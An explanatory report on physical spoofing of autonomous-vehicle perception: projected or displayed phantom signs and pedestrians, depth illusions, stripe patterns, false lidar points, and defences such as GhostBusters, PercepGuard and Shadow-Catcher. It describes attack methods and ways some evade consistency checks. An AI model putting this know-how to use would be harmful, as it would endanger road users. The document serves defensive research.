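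The formula fails if the figure moves. A picture on the back of a van that stays the same distance ahead of the car doesn't grow, so it looks like an object travelling at the car's speed. A video can also change the figure's size as it plays.

### What a flat surface cannot do

When a camera moves, nearby things shift more in its image than distant ones. This is motion parallax, which *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) lists among the depth cues that work with one eye. On a flat surface, the shifts follow a strict rule. Every point of a plane moves from its old position (x, y) to its new one (x′, y′) by the same transformation, called a homography:

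x′ = (a·x + b·y + c) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

y′ = (d·x + e·y + k) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

The eight constants depend on how the camera moved and where the plane is, but they are the same for every point on the plane. Four points on the plane are enough to calculate them, as long as no three lie on one line. The homography then predicts where any other point on the plane will land, so a point that lands elsewhere is not on the plane.

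The test works well at close range. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 50 mm sideways in front of a face 0.5 m away, the tip of a nose that stands out by 25 mm appears about 5 pixels from where it would if the face were a flat photograph.

Pedestrians are a much harder case. If two parts of a person's body differ in distance by 0.3 m and the camera moves 0.3 m sideways, the departure from the homography is 0.9 pixels at 10 m but only 0.1 pixels at 30 m. Driving 5 m forwards from 30 m away gives about 0.1 pixels at the feet and less near the horizon. At that distance, this test can't distinguish a real pedestrian from a poster. Walking adds another problem, because a person's moving arms and legs depart from the homography whether she is on the street or in a video on a screen.

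*EyeDAS* (2022), a study of how car cameras could tell flat objects from solid ones, argues that existing liveness methods don't suit driving. A method built for one kind of object, such as a face, doesn't generalise to cars and pedestrians, and these methods don't allow for how quickly a car has to decide.

In traffic, comparing a figure's motion with that of its surroundings is more useful. A person in an advertisement moves in the image by the same homography as the slogan and border, while a real pedestrian moves differently from the shop front behind her. The depth model in GhostBusters also relies on apparent motion between frames.

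### Two cameras and a road sign

A stereo system has two cameras side by side and needs no movement. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, is

disparity = f × B / Z

where B is the distance between the cameras, or baseline. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a baseline of 0.3 m as in line with common stereo set-ups for automated driving. With that baseline and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a real sign at 20 m has a disparity of 15 pixels. Trees 50 m away have a disparity of 6, so the sign stands out from its background by 9 pixels. If a billboard at 20 m displays the same sign, the sign and the billboard around it both have a disparity of 15 and the difference is zero.

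Since genuine signs are flat too, the cue is the sign's separation from whatever surrounds it in the image.

Some genuine signs have no gap between them and their background, such as one bolted to a tunnel wall or displayed on an electronic panel above a motorway. A gap doesn't prove that a sign is genuine either, because a prankster's printed stop sign can also stand clear of its background. So does a life-size cardboard cut-out of a pedestrian, and its image grows at the same rate as a real pedestrian's as the car approaches. Only its flatness would reveal it, but at 30 m the relief of a real body is too small to measure.

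### Depth guessed from one image

A monocular depth model is appealing for spoof detection because it needs neither a second camera nor movement. However, it estimates depth from patterns in its training images, where shading and converging lines usually meant real depth. A skilled street artist can therefore fool it by reproducing those patterns on flat pavement.

In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) tested how models respond to flat art that seems three-dimensional. They collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements, about 80% of them outdoors. They outlined each illusion by hand, excluding any real people or objects on it, and made four crops of each photograph that showed less of the surrounding scene.

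They measured invented relief with second differences. For three neighbouring values a, b and c, the second difference is

a − 2b + c

On a flat surface, the inverse of distance changes evenly across the image, so three evenly spaced points might have values of 2, 3 and 4. Adding the outer two values and subtracting twice the middle one gives zero, however steeply the surface slopes. If a false bump changes the middle value to 5, the result is −4. The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) adds up the largest 10% of these results inside each illusion, ignoring their signs, and combines the totals for the full and cropped images. The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the results change between the full and cropped images. Lower scores are better on both measures.

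All the models tested predicted relief that wasn't there. DCS ranged from 460 for the smallest version of Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM. To check that the illusions were responsible, the researchers used an image editor to replace four of them with ordinary texture. DCS was 861 for the original images and 54 for the edited ones.

In the researchers' plots for the Depth Anything family, the false relief was generally stronger in cropped images than in full ones. In one driving scene, the model's output showed a painted section of road as flat when the input was the whole street, but showed obstacles when the input was only that section. A spoof detector that crops to the detected object before estimating its depth would therefore lose the context that helps most.

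Newer models were not always safer. Depth Anything V2 had about twice the DCS of the first version at each model size, apparently because it produces sharper detail, including detail that isn't there.

DCS can't be converted into metres because it first stretches the depths in each region to a common range. It therefore reflects the shape of the false relief more than its size. Some of the models also output distance instead of its inverse. Correct distances on a sloping road do not change evenly from row to row, so even a perfect output from such a model would not score zero. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

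### Teaching a model that murals are flat

The same team proposed a fix called Grounded Self-Distillation. They kept an unchanged copy of Depth Anything V2 as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, by adjusting about 4 million added parameters. Inside each outlined illusion, the training penalised curvature and pulled the student's depth estimates towards flat surfaces fitted to a narrow ring around the picture. Elsewhere, it kept the student's estimates close to the teacher's. The team mixed in ordinary street photographs so that the student wouldn't learn to flatten everything.

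The proposed repair cut DCS from 995 to 59 and CCS by 87%. A low DCS is not enough, because a model that reported every scene as flat would score perfectly. Retraining the model's whole image encoder instead lowered DCS further, to 28, but the model could then pick the nearer of two points in ordinary photographs only 58.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The proposed repair scored 96.1% on that test.

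The student model still infers depth from appearance. It has learned that certain kinds of picture are usually flat, and it failed on a drawing of a prominent cube and on a photorealistic scene seen from far away. The team has not tested whether it also treats real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps as flat, which would be dangerous in a car.

### Stereo against pictures, screens and glass

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, compared inferred and measured depth on the same scenes. They filmed 72 real scenes with a stereo camera and used a lidar depth camera to obtain the true distances. The scenes contained three kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, pictures on paper, and videos replayed on screens. The table gives the average error in disparity:

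| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Monocular models | 5.8 to 21.2 pixels |
| Monocular models, rescaled to fit the true depth | 4.4 to 5.7 pixels |
| Multi-view models (Dust3R and VGGT) | 6.2 to 6.7 pixels |
| Stereo matching | 1.6 to 2.4 pixels |

Stereo matching did best because the shift in painted details between the two cameras' images depends on where the flat surface is, whatever the details depict. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) describes a smaller collection built on the same contrast, containing 26 stereo scenes of false holes in walls and similar tricks that easily fool monocular models.

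Dust3R and VGGT can compare several views, but Yao and colleagues found that they relied heavily on cues within a single image. A second camera therefore helps only if the software uses the differences between the images.

The repaired model from *The 3D Mirage* later reached an error of 1.75 pixels on these scenes, close to that of stereo matching. But the test rescaled the model's output to fit the true depth, which isn't available to a car on the road. Nguyen, Xu and Huang also point out that the scenes are mostly table-top objects and indoor walls. Disparities are much smaller on a road, so the same error in pixels matters more.

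Glass and mirrors reverse the advantage of stereo methods. The real scenes had no mirrors, so Yao and colleagues also used Booster, a dataset with many transparent and shiny objects. RAFT-Stereo, a typical stereo method, was off by more than 2 pixels for 13.1% of the pixels on ordinary surfaces and 67.8% on transparent ones. A window can show both a reflection and the view behind it, so the software may match either of those instead of the glass.

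The team's own method uses a vision-language model to locate glass and mirrors, then adjusts how much it relies on stereo accordingly. This reduced the share of bad pixels on transparent surfaces, but only to 56.8%. On pictures and screens, its average error was 1.8 pixels, no better than ordinary stereo.

Even with accurate matching, tests of depth, motion or focus can't expose a reflection in a clean mirror as flat, because the reflected image has optical depth. A reflected pedestrian seems to stand behind the glass, and her image has relief, grows at the right rate for that distance and shifts against the mirror's frame. A photograph reflected in the mirror still produces a flat image.

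### Stripes that match in the wrong place

Stereo software takes a small part of the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if a pattern repeats every s pixels, a match at disparity d looks about as good as one at d + s, d − s or any other whole number of repeats away.

For example, a fence 20 m away might have posts 0.2 m apart, which repeat every 10 pixels in the image. The correct disparity is 15 pixels, but disparities of 5 and 25 pixels also match well, and they would put the fence at 60 m and 12 m.

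In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi stresses that ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

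The announcement gives no error rates, and the team will not present the study until November 2026. According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, which seems to conflict with the results in *DepthVanish*. In that study, a small patch with a simply repeated pattern barely changed the distance estimate (7.1 m for a true distance of 7 m), while more elaborate patterns worked much better. It is therefore still unclear how much risk plain stripes pose.

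Stripes on a billboard could mislead a spoof detector by making a displayed sign seem separate from the billboard. The Florida team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing the wrong match. The team also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more examples.

The geometry implies that movement offers another check, although none of these studies reports testing it. After the car drives 5 m towards the fence, the true distance has fallen from 20 m to 15 m, but the distance given by the false match has fallen from 12 m to 9 m. The fence therefore appears to be only 3 m closer, when a stationary object should be 5 m closer.

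Attackers have other ways to corrupt stereo depth. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone lamps into both cameras from 9 m away, and the software matched glare from different lamps and reported an obstacle much closer than 9 m. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that contaminating the cover of one camera can shift the combined depth estimate even when the other camera has a clean view. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a texture designed for the attack made a vehicle blend into the background in the depth estimate. Any of these attacks may cause a depth check to give false evidence.

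### Focus and viewing angle

A lens is sharp at one distance and blurs things nearer or farther away. The width of the blur in pixels is roughly

f × A × |1/Z − 1/F|

where A is the width of the lens opening, Z is the distance to the object and F is the distance at which the lens is focused. This is the stereo formula with the lens opening in place of the baseline, which explains why focus works so poorly in cars. A car camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an f/1.8 lens and pixels 3 µm wide has an opening of only 1.7 mm. If it is focused far away, it blurs a sign at 20 m by less than a tenth of a pixel.

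Focus checks are again easier for face recognition. The camera in the earlier tablet example has a 6 mm lens and pixels 1.2 µm wide. At f/1.8, focused on an eye 0.5 m away, it blurs an ear 0.1 m farther back by 5 to 6 pixels. A printed portrait may already have blurred ears, so a single image is weak evidence. But refocusing the camera farther back sharpens a real ear, whereas it blurs the whole of a flat print held upright.

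In traffic, a program can still look for blur in the projected image itself. A projector focuses at one distance, so a figure projected onto a road that slopes away from it may be sharp at the waist and blurred at the feet. But rain on the lens or movement can also blur an image unevenly.

Viewing angle helps most with large solid objects. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long is parked 5 m to the side of the camera's path, facing along the road. As the camera approaches from 50 m to 10 m, its line of sight to the car turns by about 21 degrees and more of the car's side comes into view. The car's visible width, measured across the line of sight, increases from about 2.2 m to 3.6 m. A billboard picture of the car's rear would narrow from 1.8 m to 1.6 m and never show the car's side.

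Motion reveals a picture painted on the road sooner. Suppose the picture extends from 20 m to 40 m ahead of a camera mounted 1.5 m above the road. After the car has driven 5 m, the picture is 52% taller in the image, but its near edge is only 33% wider and its far edge 14% wider. A standing figure 20 m away would grow by 33% in both height and width. The painted car in *PHANTOM* should stretch in the same way as the picture, although Shuvo and Hossain did not test this indicator.

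Real signs and pictures of signs both look narrower when viewed at an angle, so a program can use this narrowing only to check whether a sign faces the traffic. A round sign on a screen turned 40 degrees away appears 77% as wide as it is tall, as does a real sign that a lorry has knocked to the same angle.

### Short exposures, low speeds and long distances

Stereo needs only one pair of images, so it works at any speed and on a phantom that lasts a few frames. A monocular model can work from a single image, but it estimates depth rather than measuring it, even when the phantom stays visible for longer.

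The motion tests work only if the car moves while the object is visible. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 7 m in half a second but only 1.7 m in 125 milliseconds, the exposure that Ben-Gurion University (2020) reported for a sign hidden in an advertisement. In those 125 milliseconds, the real pedestrian at 30 m would grow from 60 to 64 pixels, and the small picture at 10 m would grow from 60 to 73. That difference is measurable if the object detector draws its boxes accurately. At 5 km/h, the two would differ by less than a pixel after the same exposure.

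Changes in viewing angle take longer to appear. At 50 km/h, the 40 m approach to the parked car lasts almost 3 seconds. Refocusing a lens also takes time, so a phantom may vanish before the system can compare images taken at two focus settings.

Distance weakens every measurement, as the following figures for the same camera and 0.3 m baseline show:

| Distance to object | Stereo: sign against a background 30 m behind it | Stereo: 0.3 m of relief | Motion: growth of a 1.8 m pedestrian over 5 m |
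|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 22.5 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 180 pixels |
| 20 m | 9 pixels | 0.2 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 50 m | 2.3 pixels | 0.04 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 100 m | 0.7 pixels | 0.01 pixels | 0.9 pixels |

The best stereo methods in Yao and colleagues' tests had an average error of about 1.6 pixels. An error that large would leave the sign at 20 m clearly separate from its background, but could hide most of the separation at 50 m. Averaging over the whole sign would help if the errors were random, but not if a repeated pattern shifted them all the same way. A car with a single camera can partly make up for the distance by waiting. At 50 km/h it travels another 5 m in 0.36 seconds, but then has 5 m less in which to stop.

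## Do the surroundings, the timing or a second sensor expose a false object?

At 50 m, a car's cameras can barely measure whether a figure is flat. But the car can check whether the figure is in a plausible place, how it came into view and whether other sensors detect it. This evidence comes from outside the figure's pixels, so displaying the figure on a sharper screen or projecting it onto a smoother wall doesn't remove it.

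### Signs without poles

Road signs usually hang on a pole, a gantry or a wall, and people usually stand on the ground. GhostBusters includes a model that checks whether an object fits its surroundings, and ordinary object detectors may use some of the same information. In *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), Man, Muller and colleagues drove behind a truck with a monitor on its back and showed the detector YOLOv3 pictures of people and stop signs. It recognised the people in 63% of attempts and the stop signs in 40%. The team suggests that it recognised the stop signs less often because the picture left out the pole. This is only a guess, and the stop sign in the advertisement that made a Tesla stop had no pole either.

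Physical size is a firmer clue when the car knows the distance. An object w pixels wide at distance Z has a true width of

w × Z / f

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign that appears 20 pixels wide at 10 m is only 0.2 m across, while real ones are generally at least 0.6 m. The television in the Tesla experiment was about 0.5 m high, so a stop sign in one corner of it was far too small, and a size check could have rejected it. A roadside billboard several metres high has room for a stop sign of the right size, which would pass the check.

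Models can also learn where objects usually appear, but these patterns vary by place. In American driving videos, pedestrians appear more often on the right, because the pavement on that side is closer to the car. A model that learned this pattern might flag real pedestrians in Britain as misplaced, and Man and colleagues advise against using their model in the UK without further training.

Some genuine scenes break the rules too. A window cleaner on a rope isn't standing on anything, and the stop sign that folds out from the side of an American school bus has no pole. A driver who ignores that sign may hit a child.

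### What a map can confirm

A map is the best evidence against a real stop sign put up by a prankster. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) proposes using Street View photographs in a similar way. The car sends its coordinates to Street View, fetches earlier pictures of the place and compares the sign in them with the one in front of it.

A match is good evidence that a permanent sign is genuine. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence of spoofing, because roadworks, diversions and new junctions bring genuine signs that older photographs lack. With 10,000 genuine signs for every spoofed one, as in the earlier example, a map that lacks 1% of genuine signs would cause 100 false alarms per spoofed sign, so a car that ignored every unmapped sign would mostly ignore genuine ones, such as those at roadworks.

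No map lists pedestrians, so this check works only for fixed objects.

### The price of waiting

A car that acts only on objects seen in several consecutive frames will ignore the shortest phantoms as well as brief errors. But the Tesla in the exposure test recognised half-second phantoms every time, and to ignore those, a car would have to wait longer than half a second before acting.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 12 m in 0.4 seconds. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², roughly what a car can manage on a dry road, it stops 12 m farther on than it would have done without the wait. At the point where it would have stopped, it is still travelling at

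√(2 × 8 × 12) = 13.9 m/s

which is 50 km/h. Other waits and speeds give:

| Wait | From 50 km/h: extra distance | Speed left | From 108 km/h: extra distance | Speed left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 24 km/h | 6 m | 35 km/h |
| 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 34 km/h | 12 m | 50 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 50 km/h | 30 m | 79 km/h |

After a 1-second wait at 50 km/h, the car reaches that point before it has begun to brake.

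These are worst cases, in which the object comes into view when the car has just enough room to stop. If a pedestrian is visible from 150 m away, the car has time to confirm the detection and still stop. The delay matters most when a child runs out from behind a parked van, and the child appears as suddenly as a phantom does.

On an open road, a sign should first appear small and far away, so one that appears at full size is suspicious. Bends, hills and parked vehicles can hide genuine objects until the car is close, but those objects come into view gradually. A child running at 3 m/s moves 10 cm between frames at 30 frames a second, so a body 40 cm wide takes about four frames to emerge from behind a parked van. A phantom switched on in the middle of the road appears all at once. An attacker can easily defeat this check by sliding the picture into view. The check can also cause false alarms,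 since a real object seems to appear suddenly when its confidence score first reaches the detector's threshold.

For road signs, any such rule has to run before the sign enters the kind of memory that Wang and colleagues found.

### Does it move like a person?

PercepGuard, the defence that the truck experiment tested, checks whether an object moves the way objects with its label normally do. An object tracker links the object's boxes from frame to frame. PercepGuard passes the position, height and width of each box to a small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps. The network predicts the object's class from the boxes alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. For example, a picture of a person on the back of a moving truck travels down the middle of the lane at 20 mph,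 which people don't do.

Man and colleagues trained the network on dashcam videos with five classes of object: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. It wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects and needed about five frames to reach that accuracy. The team converts this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but the test videos had 5 frames a second, so five frames covered about a second. The network may need that longer time, because a person walking across the road 20 m away moves about 70 pixels in a second but only 12 in 0.17 seconds.

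In road tests, the team displayed pictures and adversarial patterns on the truck with either the monitor or a projector in the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about 85% and 99%. Both attacks it missed used pictures of people on the monitor while the vehicles moved at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can try to change the shape of the boxes as well as the label. In tests on digitally altered videos, this reduced detection of the largest patches from 100% to 86%. In simulated driving, giving the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object brought detection to 99%. The car's own speed matters because a vehicle that stays the same distance ahead can produce nearly the same track as a person standing in front of a parked car. Detection fell to 85% when the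 attacker could also falsify the speed sensor, and to 73% with the lidar falsified too.

In the road tests, the fake image was always on something that didn't move like the object it showed. But a stop sign on a roadside billboard moves through the camera's view just as a real one does, and a pedestrian projected onto the road can stand still or walk. PercepGuard is therefore a good check for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a truck, but it would probably have accepted the projected pedestrian that made the Tesla brake.

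Real objects sometimes move oddly, so Man and colleagues recommend using an alarm to warn the planning software, not to make it ignore the object.

### Umbrellas and other cameras

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on drones that follow a person. The person opens an umbrella with an adversarial pattern, which makes the drone's tracker draw a smaller box. This makes the person appear farther away, so the drone flies closer. The paper also presents patterns that keep the track plausible, and reports that these can get past consistency checks such as PercepGuard. Requiring a plausible track lowered the attack's success rate against one tracker only from 78.7% to 76.8%.

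The same team tried VOGUES, a newer defence that looks for inconsistencies in a tracked object over time. It raised false alarms in 3.7% of ordinary cases, but in 66.3% of cases where the person opened a normal umbrella. It raised the alarm less often, in 52.4% of cases, for the attack umbrella designed to deceive the drone.

*AD²* (2026) compares the images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. This could help when light enters only one lens. However, a projection on the road is physically there, so every camera that films that part of the road will record it in the same place.

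For the lens ghosts described earlier, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, then uses consistency over time to remove false alarms. At the threshold where both error rates were equal, this method missed 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine inputs in the worst case. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* argues, without testing this, that checks over time would achieve little against its infrared patterns because most frames give the same result as the car approaches the sign.

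### What lidar and radar return

Lidar sends out pulses of near-infrared light and times their return. Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from it. Both supply their own signal, so the visible light of a projection makes no difference to them:

| Scene | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian | Points in the shape of a body | A fairly weak reflection |
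| Pedestrian projected onto the road | Flat road | No reflection from the figure |
| Pedestrian on a screen | A flat panel | A reflection from the screen's frame and supports |
| Empty road | Flat road | Little or nothing |

A projection is the easiest phantom to expose because the second sensor gives the same result as it does for an empty road. A screen is harder to expose because it is a solid object. Software that checks only whether both sensors found an object will count the screen as confirmation of the pedestrian shown on it, so it has to compare shapes as well.

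Shape doesn't help with road signs, but lidar also records the strength of each reflection. The coating that makes most signs bright in headlights should give a much stronger return than a screen. The prankster's sign would still pass with the same coating.

Lidar is also less useful at a distance. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) counted the lidar points on real pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe, Germany. The average was 455 points at 5 to 10 m, 99 at 15 to 20 m and 16 at 45 to 50 m. If the camera detects a pedestrian 8 m away but the lidar records only road, there is very probably nobody there. At 50 m, heavy rain or a dark coat might explain the missing points.

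### Why did the Tesla brake?

The Model X braked for a projected pedestrian, although its radar could not have received a reflection from the figure. The researchers inferred that the car relies on its camera to avoid missing a real pedestrian, but they observed only the braking.

Several designs would behave the same way, so one braking event isn't enough to tell which one the car uses. The car might brake when either sensor detects a pedestrian, use only the camera to detect pedestrians, or combine the two sensors and let a confident camera detection outweigh the lack of a radar reflection.

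Requiring the camera and radar to agree would have stopped the phantom, but it also makes the car miss more real pedestrians. Suppose the camera misses 1% of real pedestrians and the radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes only when both report a pedestrian misses 20.8% of them, while a car that brakes when either does misses 0.2%. An attacker who fools a single sensor can hide a real pedestrian from the first car or create a false one for the second.

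Models that learn how to combine sensors can end up behaving much like a rule that accepts an object when either sensor detects it. In the heat-lamp study, two such models detected false pedestrians that appeared only in the thermal images.

### The empty space behind an object

Attackers can also deceive lidar, by sending it false return pulses that it interprets as points on a solid object. Shadow-Catcher looks for a feature that these false objects often lack. A real object blocks the lidar's pulses, so the ground behind it produces no points. Hau and colleagues call this empty region a shadow and found one behind 597 of 607 objects in 120 scenes. If the lidar is at height H, and an object of height h has its far side at distance d, the shadow has a length of

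d × h / (H − h)

A 1.2 m tall child standing 8 m from a lidar mounted at 1.8 m casts a shadow 16 m long. If an object is at least 1.8 m tall, its shadow extends to the end of the lidar's range.

False points leave a partial shadow. The lidar normally keeps only the strongest return from each pulse, so a false point replaces the genuine one behind it. The strongest attacks known to the team could place about 200 points. At 5 to 10 m, a patch of road 2 m square returns over 800 points, so most of the road behind the false object remains visible. At 15 to 20 m, the same patch returns about 200 points, and an attacker could replace them all. The team therefore gives Shadow-Catcher an effective range of 10 m.

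The program predicts where the shadow should be and checks for points there within 0.2 m of the ground. It gives the most weight to points close to the object or near the middle of the shadow, because stray points are more common at the edges. Hau and colleagues tested it in simulation by adding false cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle in 600 recorded scenes. The true positive rate was 94% and the false positive rate was 6.9%.

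That false positive rate applies to each object. Scenes in the team's sample contained about five objects on average, so roughly 30% of such scenes would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The false alarms occurred when points from a larger object behind the real one fell inside the real one's shadow. A second stage, which examines how the points inside the shadow cluster together, can correct some of these false alarms. The missed attacks were typically in places where the lidar had recorded no ground in the first place.

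Shadow-Catcher's 10 m range is shorter than the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h under full braking, which is about 12 m. A car approaching a false object that first appears 30 m away therefore has to act before the check becomes reliable. Shadow-Catcher is more useful against an object that suddenly appears just in front of the car, because it needs only about 20 milliseconds to examine an object. It can't expose a poster or a screen, because both cast real shadows.

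### False evidence for two sensors

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested what happens when false camera and lidar evidence match. They used 400 KITTI scenes and added a picture of a car or pedestrian to each camera image. They then added a cluster of points to the lidar data at the corresponding place, 20 to 40 m ahead. The attack counted as successful if the detection software reported the right kind of object there with a confidence above 0.5:

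| False object | Successful attacks | Success rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

All these results come from simulation. Khan and Hasan edited recorded data and built no attack hardware. A real attacker would have to place both false signals at the same spot within about a tenth of a second, then keep them aligned as the car moved.

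The contribution of the camera evidence is also unclear, because the study reports no test with only the picture or only the points. The points alone might have been enough, since the software used PointPillars, a model designed to find objects in lidar data, and the false objects came from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes. In that case, the 85.5% would mainly show that a lidar model recognises a real car's points after someone has moved them.

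Khan and Hasan say the false points were added to the genuine ones, so the data may still have included the road behind each object. A shadow check might detect this, but they did not try one, and their objects were beyond Shadow-Catcher's effective range.

### How much does agreement prove?

Agreement between two sources is useful only if the same trick is unlikely to fool both. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector's boxes with the outlines that a second model draws around objects. This can catch a manipulated image if the two results disagree. But both models receive the same picture, and they could easily agree on a good phantom because it has the outline and colours that both have learned to associate with the real object.

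A camera and a lidar are more independent. Suppose both report an object for 95% of real pedestrians but for only 1% of phantoms, because most phantoms are projections. Agreement then multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is real by 95. If an attacker could also place matching points in the lidar data and fool both sensors in 85.5% of attempts, as in the simulation, agreement would multiply the odds by only 0.95 / 0.855, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the pedestrian is real.

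## How well do detectors that combine indicators work, and what should follow an alarm?

Every indicator fails under some conditions, but a detector that combines several can still catch a phantom when one of them fails.

GhostBusters, the checking program from the Tesla experiments, works this way. *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and tests. A patent application for the same detector, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), gives more of the results.

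### Four networks and a fifth

GhostBusters starts work when an object detector marks a road sign. It cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the frame and prepares four small images, one for each of four neural networks, which the researchers call experts:

| Expert | Input | What it should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where no sign belongs |
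| Surface | A close crop of the sign in colour | Brick, leaves or other texture |
| Light | The same crop, reduced to brightness | A sign that is too bright or oddly lit |
| Depth | Apparent motion between two frames | A sign that moves with the surface behind it |

For the light expert, each pixel keeps only the highest of its red, green and blue values, so a red pixel with values of 200, 20 and 30 becomes 200.

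The depth expert uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the image has moved since the previous frame. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h films a sign 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, using a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels at 30 frames a second. Between two frames the sign moves about 3.6 pixels, while trees 50 m away in the same part of the image move 1.4 pixels. If the sign is instead a projection on a wall 20 m away, the sign and the wall around it both move 3.6 pixels. GhostBusters turns these movements into a picture in which colour shows direction and brightness shows speed.

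A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It receives the values from an inner layer of each expert rather than the experts' verdicts, and these values carry more detail than a simple "real" or "fake". The extra detail matters because at least one of the four experts disagreed with the others on 90% of the images.

The whole program has about a million adjustable parameters and took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. At that speed, checking five signs in every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video would take less than a fifth of the time available per frame.

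### Which experts mattered?

The headline result is a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives on the test images. To see what each expert contributed, the researchers also tested smaller groups. The patent application gives these true positive rates, each at a threshold that produced no false positives:

| Experts used | Phantoms flagged |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
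| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

The surface expert was by far the best of these on its own, and adding the depth expert gave almost the full result. The context expert raised the final score by only 0.1 percentage points, or at most five of the 5,108 test images. It may be more useful against phantoms on smooth surfaces, where the surface expert has little to detect.

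The strangest result is that surface and light together caught 0%, although surface alone caught 79.6%. One odd image could cause this drop, because avoiding all false positives requires a threshold above the highest score of any genuine sign. In the earlier example with nine inputs, the highest genuine score was 0.7, and two of the four spoofs scored above it. If that genuine input had scored 0.95, no spoof would have passed the threshold, and the true positive rate would have dropped from 50% to 0%. Small differences between the rows of this table are therefore weak evidence of how useful each expert is.

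Nassi and colleagues also trained a single network on the same task to test whether separate experts were worthwhile. It flagged 97.6% of phantoms at zero false positives according to their article, but only 90.6% according to the patent application. GhostBusters missed 0.6%, which is a quarter of the single network's miss rate by the first figure and about a sixteenth by the second, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

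### What the tests covered

The genuine signs came from dashcam videos of city streets at night. For the phantoms, the researchers projected 40 types of traffic sign onto nine surfaces and drove past them. A sign detector then found and cropped the signs in both sets of videos, which produced 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images. The context expert had a further 20,658 images of places with and without signs.

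The test images were 20% of the combined collection, so many probably came from the same drives as the training images. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on one frame can do well on the next by memorizing the scene. The researchers partly addressed this by adding test frames with phantoms on surfaces that were not in the training set, but the single figure of 99.4% doesn't show how well GhostBusters did on those frames.

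The genuine signs and the phantoms also came from separate drives. If the phantom drives covered only a few streets, a network could learn to recognise the street lamps there instead of the projection. A fairer test would use footage of genuine signs and phantoms from the same streets on the same nights.

Nassi and colleagues suggest mounting a projector on the roof of the car with the dashcam as an easy way to collect more data. The phantom then stays in the same place in every frame, so it is simple to label. But the surface behind it moves through the image, whereas a phantom from a roadside projector moves with the surface. A depth expert trained on such videos could learn to rely on this mismatch in motion, which most attacks would not produce.

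The tests did not cover daylight. Projections are weakest then, but the spoof detector would still have to check every genuine sign, and its behaviour on sunlit or half-shaded signs is unknown. The tests also used only projected phantoms. A screen, like the one that stopped the Tesla, has no brick or leaves showing through the image, so the surface expert would have to rely on a different cue.

The tests also covered only signs. The patent application claims the method for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, but the detector would need new training for each. The context expert, for example, would have to learn that people can stand almost anywhere.

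### Seven sign detectors

A spoof detector matters only if a phantom first fools the object detector, so Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters behind seven sign detectors. Without GhostBusters, the phantoms fooled the sign detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases. The article gives the phantoms' success rate with GhostBusters as 0.01% in one place and as under 1% on average in another.

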